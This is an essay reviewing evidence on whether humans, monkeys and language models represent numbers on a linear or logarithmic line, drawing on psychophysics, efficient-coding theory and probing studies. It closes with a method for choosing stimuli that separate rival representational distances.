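Much of the case for a logarithmic line comes from experiments on people. In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked whether educated adults tell which of two digits is larger by memory or counting, or by a process like judging which of two lines is longer. People were slower when the digits were close together and when they were large, so 8 and 9 take longer to compare than 1 and 2.

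Reaction times correlated at 0.75 with log(larger/(larger − smaller)), a formula from experiments on physical quantities. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so it gives log 2 for the pairs (1, 2) and (4, 8), but log 9 for (8, 9). This dependence on ratio is a form of Weber's law, under which the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) follows the usual interpretation that these effects together imply a logarithmically compressed mental number line.

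Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2018), in *Symbolic Number Comparison Is Not Processed by the Analog Number System*, dispute this for written digits. In their account, people store digits as nodes in a network, somewhat like words. Comparisons get easier as the linear distance between the digits grows, and small digits have an advantage because they are more common. For the digits 1 to 9, the predictions of this account and a ratio-based one correlate at 0.89, ignoring the sign, so the 0.75 that Moyer and Landauer found is not enough to decide between them.

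Krajcsi and colleagues had 20 students compare every pair of digits from 1 to 9, and dot arrays with the same ratios. The ratio-based model fitted the dot comparisons fairly well, but it was less accurate for digits, and its errors there were systematic. The digit result is more relevant to language models, which read numerals.

Similarity ratings, however, support a logarithmic line. *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex* (Dehaene, 2007) cites a 1975 study by Roger Shepard and colleagues in which people rated how similar two numbers were as concepts. Multidimensional scaling of the ratings recovered a logarithmic scale whether the numbers were shown as dots, digits or words. These ratings are the closest in kind to a target matrix of all the human evidence.

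### Two lines that predict the same choices

Dehaene describes two models that both produce Weber's law, so even a perfect fit to the law would not establish that the mental number line is logarithmic. In the first model, a number n appears on the line at log n, with random noise whose standard deviation w is the same for all numbers. In the second, n appears at n itself, and the noise has standard deviation w·n, so it grows with the number.

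For a person comparing a with a larger number b, the gap between the two positions, divided by the noise in that gap, is

log(b/a) / (w√2) on the logarithmic line, and

(b − a) / (w√(a² + b²)) on the linear line.

The second formula also depends only on the ratio b/a, as dividing its top and bottom by a shows. The table gives the predicted share of correct answers for w = 0.15, which is within the range Dehaene gives for adults.

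| Ratio b/a | Logarithmic line, constant noise | Linear line, growing noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| 1.2 | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| 1.5 | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An experiment would need tens of thousands of trials to detect such small differences. The two lines predict nearly the same choices because choices depend on spacing relative to noise. On the linear line, the noise at s is ws, so a small step ds is ds/(ws) in units of noise. Adding up these steps from a to b gives log(b/a)/w, exactly as on the logarithmic line. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) similarly treats how large something seems and how well people can tell it from its neighbours as two aspects of one representation.

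A language model has no such noise, because the same prompt produces the same activation each time, apart from rounding. A researcher can therefore measure the spacing directly, and the linear and logarithmic models predict different activation matrices. But Weber's law in people gives little reason to expect a logarithmic line in a network, since people would behave the same way if their line were linear and their noise grew with the number.

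When a researcher averages a number's activations over several sentences, the variation between sentences acts something like noise. If the vectors for 900 vary a hundred times as much as the vectors for 9, dividing distances by this variation would make a linear line look logarithmic.

### Looking for the noise in monkeys

The two models do differ in the shape of the noise. Noise that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale has a longer tail towards large numbers on a linear scale. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, looked for this asymmetry in two monkeys that had learned to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. They also recorded from 352 neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, about a third of which responded most to a particular number from 1 to 5.

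For each number, they plotted how often the monkeys answered "same" to different second displays, and how strongly the neurons responded. They then fitted a symmetric bell curve to each plot on four scales. The table gives the average R².

| Scale | Monkeys' answers | Neurons while viewing the dots | Neurons while remembering them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Square root | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
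| Power law, β = 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

All three compressed scales fitted significantly better than the linear one. The differences in fit among the compressed scales were much smaller, so the results are good evidence for compression but weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale specifically.

According to Dehaene, Randy Gallistel doubts that neurons' responses can show whether the number line is linear or logarithmic. If each neuron were an ideal detector of its preferred number, reading from a linear line with noise that grows with the number, its responses would show the same asymmetry. Dehaene replies that this adds a deeper line behind the neurons, and that one could keep adding such lines forever. His reply is a reason to prefer the simpler description, but it doesn't show that there is no deeper line.

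### Placing numbers on a line in Amazonia

Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, asked 33 Mundurucu adults and children to show the spacing between numbers directly. The Mundurucu are an Amazonian people with few number words and little formal schooling. The screen showed a line with one dot at the left end and ten at the right. Participants saw or heard other numbers, as dots, tones, Mundurucu words or Portuguese words, and pointed to where each belonged on the line. They were trained only on the two ends.

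The Mundurucu put 3 or 4 in the middle of the line. The midpoint is 5.5 on a linear scale, 3.2 on a logarithmic scale and 3.9 on a cube-root scale, so their answers don't show that the scale is specifically logarithmic. The researchers tested whether adding a logarithmic term to a linear regression improved the fit, but it would also do so if the answers followed another compressed scale.

American adults placed English and Spanish number words, and sets of 1 to 10 dots, linearly. Their answers were compressed for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots, which are hard to count. The Mundurucu with the most schooling placed Portuguese number words linearly, but still compressed Mundurucu words and dots. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that people start with a logarithmic intuition and that the linear number line is a cultural invention.

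Cantlon and colleagues objected in 2009 that the Mundurucu could have a linear mental line with noise that grows with the number. On this view, participants report how similar a number is to each end of the range, which depends on the ratio between the two, rather than how far apart they are.

In *Response to Comment on "Log or Linear?"* (Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, 2009), the original researchers give three reasons to doubt the objection. It requires people to judge fine degrees of similarity between numbers they can easily tell apart, such as 3 and 10. It also requires a sense of distance that people somehow don't use when asked to place numbers in space. And it doesn't explain why the same person would place Portuguese number words linearly and dots logarithmically. The third reason seems the strongest, because it rests on data. The researchers also cite the shape of the noise in monkeys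 and in human brain scans, which so far supports the logarithmic model.

The task may instead measure strategy. *Money counts* (2025) reviews the argument that people place numbers by proportional reasoning, for example by judging what share of the whole line a number should take up. Their answers could then be curved or straight even if they have no such line in their heads.

The most relevant result for a model trained on text is probably that educated adults place number words linearly, because such people wrote many of the numerals and number words in the training text. The argument from perception therefore supports a logarithmic target less clearly for numerals than for sets of dots.

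### Deriving the line from how often numbers occur

Piantadosi (2016), in *A rational analysis of the approximate number system*, notes that earlier derivations of the logarithmic line assumed that relative change is what matters psychologically. This comes close to assuming the answer. Efficient coding instead starts from how often each number occurs. A system with limited resources should represent common values more precisely than rare ones, and small numbers are much more common than large ones.

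Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, work this out for a population of N noisy neurons, each tuned to a preferred value. Let p(s) be the frequency of the value s, d(s) the number of neurons per unit of s, and g(s) their peak firing rate. Where neurons are denser, they are also more narrowly tuned, and the accuracy at s is proportional to d(s)²g(s). To transmit as much information as possible, the population should maximise

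∫ p(s) log(d(s)² g(s)) ds,

with the total number of neurons fixed at N and the average total firing rate fixed at R.

At the maximum, moving a few neurons from one value to another must make no difference. The gain from an extra neuron at s is proportional to p(s)/d(s), so this ratio must be the same everywhere, which gives d(s) = N p(s). The best firing rate is constant. The smallest noticeable difference is then proportional to 1/p(s), so more frequent values are distinguished more precisely.

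The position of s on the internal line is the number of neurons with preferred values below it. If p(s) is proportional to s^(−α), counting from 1 gives a position proportional to

∫₁ˢ t^(−α) dt = log s if α = 1, and (s^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) otherwise.

Distances on this line are logarithmic when α = 1 and follow the power law with β = 1 − α when α < 1. If all numbers were equally common, the line would be linear. The table compares the predicted distances with those on a linear and a logarithmic line, using the ten numbers from 1 to 1,000 spaced by ratio.

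| α | Predicted line | Spearman with linear | Spearman with logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | s^0.5 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 0.77 | s^0.23 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | log s | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The third row uses the exponent that Cacioli measured for whole numbers in web text. The formula gives approximately logarithmic compression over a narrower range of α than the 0.5 to 1.5 that Cacioli states. At 0.5, the predicted distances are much closer to those on the linear line. At 1.5, the predicted distance between a and b is |1/√a − 1/√b|, which puts 1 and 2 about four times as far apart as 100 and 1,000. On the logarithmic line, 100 and 1,000 are 3.3 times as far apart as 1 and 2.

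### A different objective gives a different exponent

The prediction also depends on what the system optimises. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) considers a population of neurons that minimises the average square of the discrimination threshold, which is the smallest noticeable difference. The best density of neurons is proportional to √p(s), and the best firing rate to 1/√p(s). If p(s) is proportional to s^(−α) and distance is measured by counting the neurons between two numbers, the position of s on the line is proportional to s^(1−α/2), except at α = 2, where the line is logarithmic.

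Because the firing rate now varies, equal numbers of neurons don't give equal precision. The threshold is proportional to p(s)^(−1/4), so a line on which equal distances are equally easy to notice follows s^(1−α/4). At α = 1, distance follows √s if it is defined by the number of neurons and s^0.75 if it is defined by how easy differences are to notice. With the information objective, both definitions give log s.

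More generally, if the objective averages accuracy raised to a power γ below 1/3, the threshold is proportional to p(s)^(−1/(1−3γ)). The line of equal precision is then s^(1−α/(1−3γ)), which becomes logarithmic when α = 1 − 3γ. The squared-threshold objective has γ = −1, and the information objective is the limit as γ approaches 0.

Ganguli and Simoncelli tested the predictions on two properties of sound and three of vision, including pitch and the orientation of edges. The information objective fitted the data far better than the discrimination objective. They did not test number, and they think efficiency is less likely to explain specialised later stages of processing than early sensory ones.

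For language models, the frequencies in the training text are measurable, but the rest of the derivation doesn't apply directly. Training minimises errors in predicting the next token, not an average over noisy neurons with a fixed firing budget. Cacioli treats this difference as a natural experiment on whether the frequencies alone can produce a compressed line. A logarithmic line in a network would be compatible with the idea that they can, but testing it would require training networks on text with different values of α and checking whether β changes with α.

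## Do language models place numbers on a linear or a logarithmic line?

In nearly every direct comparison, the distances between a language model's representations of numbers fit a logarithmic line better than a linear one. But the fit is close only when the numbers cover a wide range, and the representations also contain information about individual digits. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what their methods can detect and which numbers they used.

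### Linear probes that predict logarithms

Other researchers cite *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) as evidence that language models place numbers on a linear scale. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the models' activations.

"Linearly" in the title means that a linear probe was enough (a small neural network did no better), not that the numbers were evenly spaced. The probes predicted log₂ a, not a, in every experiment because the numbers varied so widely. Cacioli treats the study as evidence for linear spacing and then explains how to reconcile it with logarithmic results, but the study doesn't conflict with those results.

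The study is also not good evidence for a logarithmic line, because the probes' high R² could come mostly from the length of the numbers. A probe using only the number of digits would reach an R² of 0.99 on this dataset, compared with about 0.30 for one using only position on a linear line. The probes did recover more than length, since they predicted the actual numbers better than random numbers with the same number of digits, but at every layer fewer than half of their predictions were within 1% of the true value.

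One experiment suggests that Mistral does not add numbers using the value that a probe recovers. At each digit, the probe could read the value of the digits so far, such as 567 at the 7 of 5678. The researchers replaced the activation at that 7 with the activation from the same position in 9999, where the value so far is 999. Mistral then answered as if the number were 5698, with only one digit changed.

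*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) extended the probes to two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A single linear probe for the number's log₂ worked for both, with a median error of about 2.3% on made-up questions and 19% on scientific papers. This doesn't show that the two notations share one number line, because a probe trained on both could combine two separate directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with an R² of 0.56 and 0.34.

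The models also failed to use much of this information in their answers. Linear classifiers identified the larger of two numbers with over 90% accuracy, but the seven open models tested answered correctly only 50–70% of the time when the notations differed. Training the models on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it to 95%.

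### A number line from principal components

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured spacing directly. They sampled numbers from groups around powers of ten, such as 1 to 20, 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt showed three numbers, each repeated after an equals sign, then a fourth number followed by an equals sign. They took the activation at the last equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the fourth number, and kept only numbers the model repeated correctly.

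They then reduced the activations to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction with the most variance. Each group's numbers are about ten times as large as those in the group before. On a linear line, each step between groups is ten times as long as the previous one, and on a logarithmic line all the steps are equal. The growth index is the factor by which the steps grow, so it is 10 for a linear line and 1 for a logarithmic line. For the power law |a^β − b^β| it is 10^β, so an index below 1 corresponds to a negative β, which compresses the line even more than a logarithm does.

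They also used partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method that finds the direction most closely related to a target, here the numbers themselves. The order columns give the Spearman correlation between position on the line and the true order. The results for each method come from the layer with the best fit.

| Model | Growth index, PCA | Order, PCA | Growth index, PLS | Letters: growth index, PCA | Letters: order, PCA |
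|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.97 | 2.62 | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 4.65 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 0.96 | 14.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.41 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

With PCA, every index is far below 10, which is strong evidence against linear spacing along this direction. The index for Llama 3.1 8B means little, because its numbers are not in order. With PLS, the indices range from nearly logarithmic to roughly linear. Mistral's index is 1.05 with PCA and 14.87 ± 8.28 with PLS, at a different layer. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that PLS favours whichever direction fits its target, so it can distort the spacing. This weakness of linear probes, described earlier, is a good reason to trust the PCA results more.

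But the number of digits could also explain the PCA results. The average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next, so a network that stored only the number of digits would have a growth index of about 1. To check for effects of length, the researchers repeated the experiment with random strings of letters as long as the numbers. They emphasise that the main direction accounted for less of the variance with letters (16% to 24%) than with numbers (31% to 60%). In Pythia, however, letters and numbers had almost the same growth index and a similar order. Length could therefore explain the compression in that model, though probably not in GPT-2, where the letter strings were hardly in order.

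### Digit circles and waves

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. When it compared numbers that differed in a single digit, it was right 94% of the time if they differed in the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds, although a difference in the hundreds should be the easiest to detect on any number line.

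Levy and Geva then trained probes on the numbers from 1 to 2,000 to place each digit on its own circle, with 9 next to 0. On held-out numbers, these probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other number bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20%. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle found the exact value less than 1% of the time.

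That last result is weak evidence against a number line, because even a good approximate number line would fail a test of exact recovery. Suppose a probe's errors on a line from 1 to 2,000 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40. The R² would be 0.995, but rounding the probe's output would give the exact number only 1% of the time.

A further experiment tested whether the model uses the circles. Flipping a number's activation to the opposite side of one circle should change the corresponding digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and a close one in about half. A similar edit based on a linear probe gave the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also stores the number in other ways.

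Cacioli also cites a 2025 study by Kadlčík and colleagues, which found that models from different families represent numbers with similar waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) finds that the waves in the embedding layer are almost the same in every family, and that strengthening them can reduce arithmetic errors.

Waves alone cannot produce a logarithmic line. A wave with period T gives the number a the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), so the squared distance between a and b is

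2 − 2cos(2π(a − b)/T).

The distance between a and b depends only on a − b, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 101 and 102, whatever the periods of the waves. If later layers are logarithmic, the model must add something to the waves or change them.

### Numerical distance mixed with edit distance

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They predicted the ratings from a logarithmic distance and from edit distance. They also tried prompts that marked the numbers as integers or as strings of text. The table gives the average share of variation in the ratings (R²) that each distance explained.

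| Prompt | Logarithmic only | Edit distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Marked as integers | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked as strings | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

With plain numbers, replacing the logarithmic distance with |a − b| lowered the combined score from 0.73 to 0.57. The comparison covers all numbers up to 999, so a choice of widely spaced numbers can't explain the drop. But the logarithmic distance in this study is 1 − exp(−|log a − log b|), which equals one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It levels off for numbers far apart, while |a − b| does not. R² depends on the sizes of the distances, not just their order, so some of the logarithmic distance's advantage may come from this levelling off.

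The researchers also trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict both kinds of distance. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe was less accurate, at 0.65. Both probes use the activation just before the model answers, so they recover a comparison of two numbers, not the distance between the activations for those numbers.

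Similar spelling can also cause wrong decisions. In one test question, the target concentration was 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose the closer of 685 and 791. Over many such questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the number with more similar digits 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

### Comparing both lines with the same activations

The most direct comparison comes from Cacioli's March 2026 study, which used RSA with both a linear and a logarithmic target matrix. It tested 26 numbers: every whole number from 1 to 10, then 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. The two main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five sentences and planned the main tests before collecting the data.

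The logarithmic line fitted better in both models at all 16 layers in the second half of the network, with both cosine and Euclidean distance. At Llama's best layers, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic line and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, gave the same result, but its correlation peaked lower, at about 0.79 (excluding the last layer). The version of Llama without instruction training matched the logarithmic line about as well as the instruction-trained version, so the geometry seems to come from the original training on text.

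Cacioli compared numbers with nouns of similar frequency to test whether frequency alone could explain the pattern. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings and were almost unrelated to frequency. In a further test, logarithmic distance explained 55–63% of the variance in activation distances after allowing for the number of digits, and the number of digits explained 8–15% after allowing for logarithmic distance. Across the 26 numbers, log a and the number of digits correlate at 0.93, so separating their effects relies mainly on numbers with the same number of digits.

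The models' answers were less consistent than the geometry. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities in different formats was larger, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5% of the time, Mistral 74.8% and Qwen 83.9%. In Llama and Qwen, accuracy depended on the ratio of the quantities, as Weber's law predicts. To tell two quantities apart, Llama needed an estimated relative difference of 20% and Qwen 18%. Both estimates are within the human range, but their margins of error were very wide. Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference.

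In another test, Mistral was right only 50% of the time when comparing ordinary numerals such as 47 and 83. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has the right geometry but cannot use it. The prompt seems a more likely cause, because both main models scored over 97% on comparisons of numerals elsewhere in the same study. Mistral also scored at least 99.9% in Cacioli's later study of digit-count boundaries.

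To test which layers affect comparisons, Cacioli moved activations along the direction that best predicted log a and measured the change in the probability of the answer. In Llama, this had 4.1 times the effect of moving them along a random direction at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the match with the logarithmic line was closest. In Mistral, the ratios were 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22. The effects were small, with an average change in probability of 0.028 at Llama's layer 5. Cacioli reports the change at layer 23 as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another, so it's unclear how steep the decline is. The probe used to find the direction is also weak, because it fitted 4,096 weights to 26 numbers and was perfect at every layer. The model could use magnitude at later layers along some other direction.

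### How the choice of numbers affects the result

The 26 numbers are spaced by roughly equal ratios, and half of them are 30 or less. As the earlier comparison of number ranges showed, such a set separates the linear and logarithmic lines well. But it is poor for finding digit circles, because sixteen of the numbers end in 0 and so fall on the same point of the units circle.

Cacioli planned to look for waves only if all three lines in the study (linear, logarithmic and power law) fitted badly. That didn't happen, so the test was never run. A good fit doesn't rule out waves, though, because waves with periods of 2, 5 or 10 could have little effect on the distances between these numbers.

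Results differ over narrower ranges of numbers. In a study of digit-count boundaries, Cacioli tested six models on the numbers from 4 to 20 and on 13 numbers from 70 to 130. The table shows the range, across models, of each model's highest correlation with logarithmic distance, alone and with a constant added for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100.

| Numbers | Logarithmic distance | With the constant added |
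|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 0.60–0.93 | 0.70–0.96 |
| 70 to 130 | 0.14–0.44 | 0.32–0.68 |

The linear and logarithmic lines are almost the same between 70 and 130, so the low scores count against both. One possible cause of the low scores is the last digit. If the 13 numbers were evenly spaced, they were multiples of five, and their last digits alternated between 0 and 5. Those digits are opposite each other on a digit circle, so 70 could be closer to 80 than to 75 in the model's representation.

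The jump at 10 also appears in single steps. On a logarithmic line, the step from 9 to 10 is 1.05 times the average of the other steps between 4 and 20. In the six models, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the others. Tokenization can't fully explain the jump, because it also appeared in Llama 3, which uses one token each for 9 and 10. Temperatures showed no such jump at the boundary between cold and hot.

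### Does the frequency of numbers predict the spacing?

Cacioli attributes the logarithmic line to how often numbers occur in text. In 6 million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of the number s was roughly proportional to s^(−0.77). The simplest efficient-coding rule, derived in the previous section, then predicts a power law with β = 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. But the β that best fitted the activations was about 0.01 in all three models.

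The difference between a β of 0.23 and a β of 0.01 is large. On a power-law line, the step from 500 to 1,000 is 500^β times as long as the step from 1 to 2, which is 4.2 times for 0.23 and 1.06 times for 0.01. The alternative objective, which minimises squared discrimination thresholds, is further off, with a β of 0.61 or 0.81 depending on how distance is defined.

The gap may arise because the web pages came from OpenWebText, a public collection, rather than from the models' own training data. A frequency exponent of 0.99 in the training data would remove the gap. Distances between activations may also level off, as they do in the theory of Karkada and colleagues. This could lower β, because Cacioli fitted it to the sizes of the distances. For example, if activation distance grew as the square root of distance on the line, the ratio of 4.2 would shrink to 2.0, which corresponds to a β of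 0.12.

Three different models also gave the same β of 0.01, which is suspicious. If the fitting procedure could not go below 0.01, the best β might be zero or negative. This is plausible because AlQuabeh and colleagues' growth indices for Pythia and GPT-2 correspond to β values of about −0.27 and −0.24. Their index for Mistral corresponds to 0.02, close to Cacioli's value for a later version of that model.

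Comparing models trained on different texts is a better test of the frequency explanation. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the whole numbers up to 10,000 in four training datasets and measured the growth index in nine models trained on them. Models whose training data had relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, as efficient coding predicts, and were better at comparing numbers. But the nine models cover only four frequency distributions, and the datasets may differ in other ways that affect the number line.

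Efficient coding also predicts that common numbers should be represented more precisely. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much the activations for each of the 26 numbers varied across the five sentences. Contrary to the prediction, activations varied more for small numbers, which are more common. In Llama, the fitted trend along the main direction for magnitude puts the variation for 1,000 at about 27% of that for 1. The decline was much smaller when averaged over the whole space, and it nearly vanished after removing each sentence's average effect.

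Cacioli suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts, so their activations depend more on the sentence. The result also rules out one alternative explanation for the logarithmic line, that numbers are evenly spaced but the noise grows with the number. In these models the variation doesn't grow, and the distances themselves are compressed.

### Numbers with units

Cacioli also found logarithmic geometry for durations from one second to one year and for lengths from one metre to 1,000 km, but here it may come from the units. "120 seconds" was less similar to "2 minutes" than to other durations in seconds. A model that grouped durations by unit, and put minutes between seconds and hours, would match a logarithmic line fairly well without placing durations on a common scale. The models also did no better than chance at comparing durations or comparing lengths.

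Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, give more direct evidence that models treat the number and the unit separately. They asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. If a model converted both lengths to a common scale, its preference should depend on their ratio.

For Qwen3-4B, the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer. Which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 82%. When the lengths differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the ratio explained 2% and the two comparisons explained 76%. When the researchers replaced parts of the activations with parts from other questions, they could control the answer more reliably through the difference in numbers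 and the difference in units than through the two lengths on a common scale.

For quantities with units, a target matrix based on a weighted sum of the distance between numbers and the distance between units therefore seems more plausible than one based on physical size. The study doesn't help to choose between the linear and logarithmic lines, because its main analysis used only logarithms.

### How the task changes the geometry

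Hu and colleagues placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, and whether a number is even or prime. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics. In most tasks, the similarity between two numbers fell steadily as the linear distance between them grew, and it also depended on their ratio. These results don't show whether the line is linear or logarithmic, because the two kinds of distance correlate at 0.85 for these nine numbers. They are evidence against a single digit circle as the main geometry, because 1 and 9 would be closer on the circle than 1 and 4.

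A better sign of compression is that two large numbers are more similar than two small ones with the same difference, just as 8 and 9 are closer together than 1 and 2 on a logarithmic line. BERT's activations showed this pattern in every task where the researchers tested for it. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 showed it when the sentence was about a larger number or the next number, but not when it was about a smaller number or the previous one. Compression therefore seems to depend on the task, at least in this model.

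Activations for different tasks also lay along largely different directions. In the mathematical model, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variance in another. But once the activations were rotated, shifted and rescaled to match, the average mismatch between tasks was 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 for shuffled numbers. The numbers were therefore arranged similarly relative to each other across tasks. Averaging activations across tasks would hide the difference in directions, and could also hide differences in compression.

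### How far are the findings compatible?

The methods answer different questions, and only some can distinguish the two number lines.

| Study | Numbers | Measurement | Can it tell the two lines apart? | Can it detect individual digits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 to 10 digits | Linear probe for log a | No | Only by replacing activations |
| AlQuabeh and colleagues | Near powers of ten | Spacing along one direction | Yes | No |
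| Levy and Geva | 1 to 2,000 | Circular probe for each digit | No | Yes |
| Marjieh and colleagues | 0 to 999 | The model's similarity ratings | Yes | Through edit distance |
| Cacioli (March 2026) | 26 numbers up to 1,000 | Distances between activations | Yes | Hardly |

Most of these results could come from a simple network that stores log₁₀ a along one direction and each digit on its own circle of radius 0.25, with the direction and the circles all at right angles to one another. Linear probes could then recover log a, and circular probes could recover every digit. For Cacioli's 26 numbers, the logarithm would account for about 85% of the average squared distance, so a logarithmic target should fit well. For the multiples of five from 70 to 130, it would account for only about 6%, and the digits would account for the rest. The same network would therefore look like a logarithmic line or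 a set of digits depending on which numbers a study used.

The toy network understates the jumps that real models show where numbers gain a digit. Its step from 9 to 10 is only 1.3 times the average of the other steps between 4 and 20, a smaller ratio than in any of the six models. Its circle for hundreds also adds very little to the distances between numbers on either side of 100, where the models show a large jump. The number of digits probably needs its own component.

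The digit results also differ on which digits are similar. Edit distance puts 100 as far from 200 as from 600, because only one digit changes in each case. A digit circle puts 1 next to 2 and opposite 6, so 100 is much closer to 200 than to 600. Levy and Geva tested circles and Marjieh and colleagues tested edit distance, but neither study compared the two.

There is good evidence that language models compress the number line, and strong evidence against a purely linear line when the numbers cover a wide range. The evidence that the line is exactly logarithmic is weaker, because the fitted spacing varies from model to model and Cacioli notes that other smooth, compressed lines would give similar correlations.

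## How can a study tell rival distances apart?

Few of the studies described so far scored two rival distances on the same activations, and some of those used items on which the rivals nearly agree. A researcher can check for this before running any model, because target matrices depend only on the items. A study designed to tell the rivals apart could follow these steps:

1. List the rival distances, including dull ones such as "same country" or "same number of digits".
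2. Compute each rival's target matrix for a large pool of possible items.
3. Correlate the target matrices with each other.
4. Choose items on which the rivals disagree.
5. Fix the layer, the prompt and the measure of activation distance.
6. Score every rival on the same activations.
7. Test the difference between the scores.

The idea of choosing items on which rival models disagree comes from vision research. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) compared six neural networks as models of how different two faces look to people. The networks shared an architecture but were trained differently. Thirty people judged random pairs of faces, and another thirty judged pairs spread evenly from identical to very different. Neither set showed clearly which network was best. For a third set, the researchers adjusted computer-generated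 faces until the networks disagreed about which pairs were most different. On these faces, a network trained to recover a face's 3D shape and texture from its image predicted people's judgements significantly better than the other five.

People judged the evenly spread pairs very consistently, but all six networks came close to the highest possible score, so the set was useless for choosing between them.

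To measure how well a set of items separates the rivals, Golan and colleagues treat each rival in turn as the truth:

U = Σₖ p(k) · f(score of k on data from k − best score of any other rival on data from k).

Here p(k) is the prior probability of rival k, and f penalises losses and near-ties much more than it rewards wide margins. For a quick check with target matrices, we can leave out f and the noise. A rival then scores 1 on its own distances, so its margin is 1 minus its highest correlation with any other rival.

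### Choosing cities for a globe and two flat maps

Suppose the rivals are great-circle distance and two versions of the raw plane, one with its edge at 180° and one with its edge in the Atlantic at 30° west. The table shows the Spearman correlations between their target matrices for three sets of cities, and the average margin of the three rivals.

| Cities | Globe and 180° map | Globe and 30° W map | The two maps | Average margin |
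|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, Los Angeles, New York, London, Keflavík | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Tokyo, Auckland, Suva, Apia, Honolulu, Anchorage | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Auckland, Suva, Apia, Anchorage, Nuuk, Keflavík | 0.18 | 0.47 | −0.28 | 0.63 |

The Pacific cities in the second row separate the globe from the usual map very well. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are only 1,150 km apart, but they lie on opposite sides of the 180° line, so the closest pair on the globe is the farthest pair on that map. These cities barely separate the globe from the map with its edge in the Atlantic, because none of them is near that edge. The third set keeps Keflavík and adds Nuuk in Greenland, which is 1,400 km from Keflavík on the other side of 30° west.

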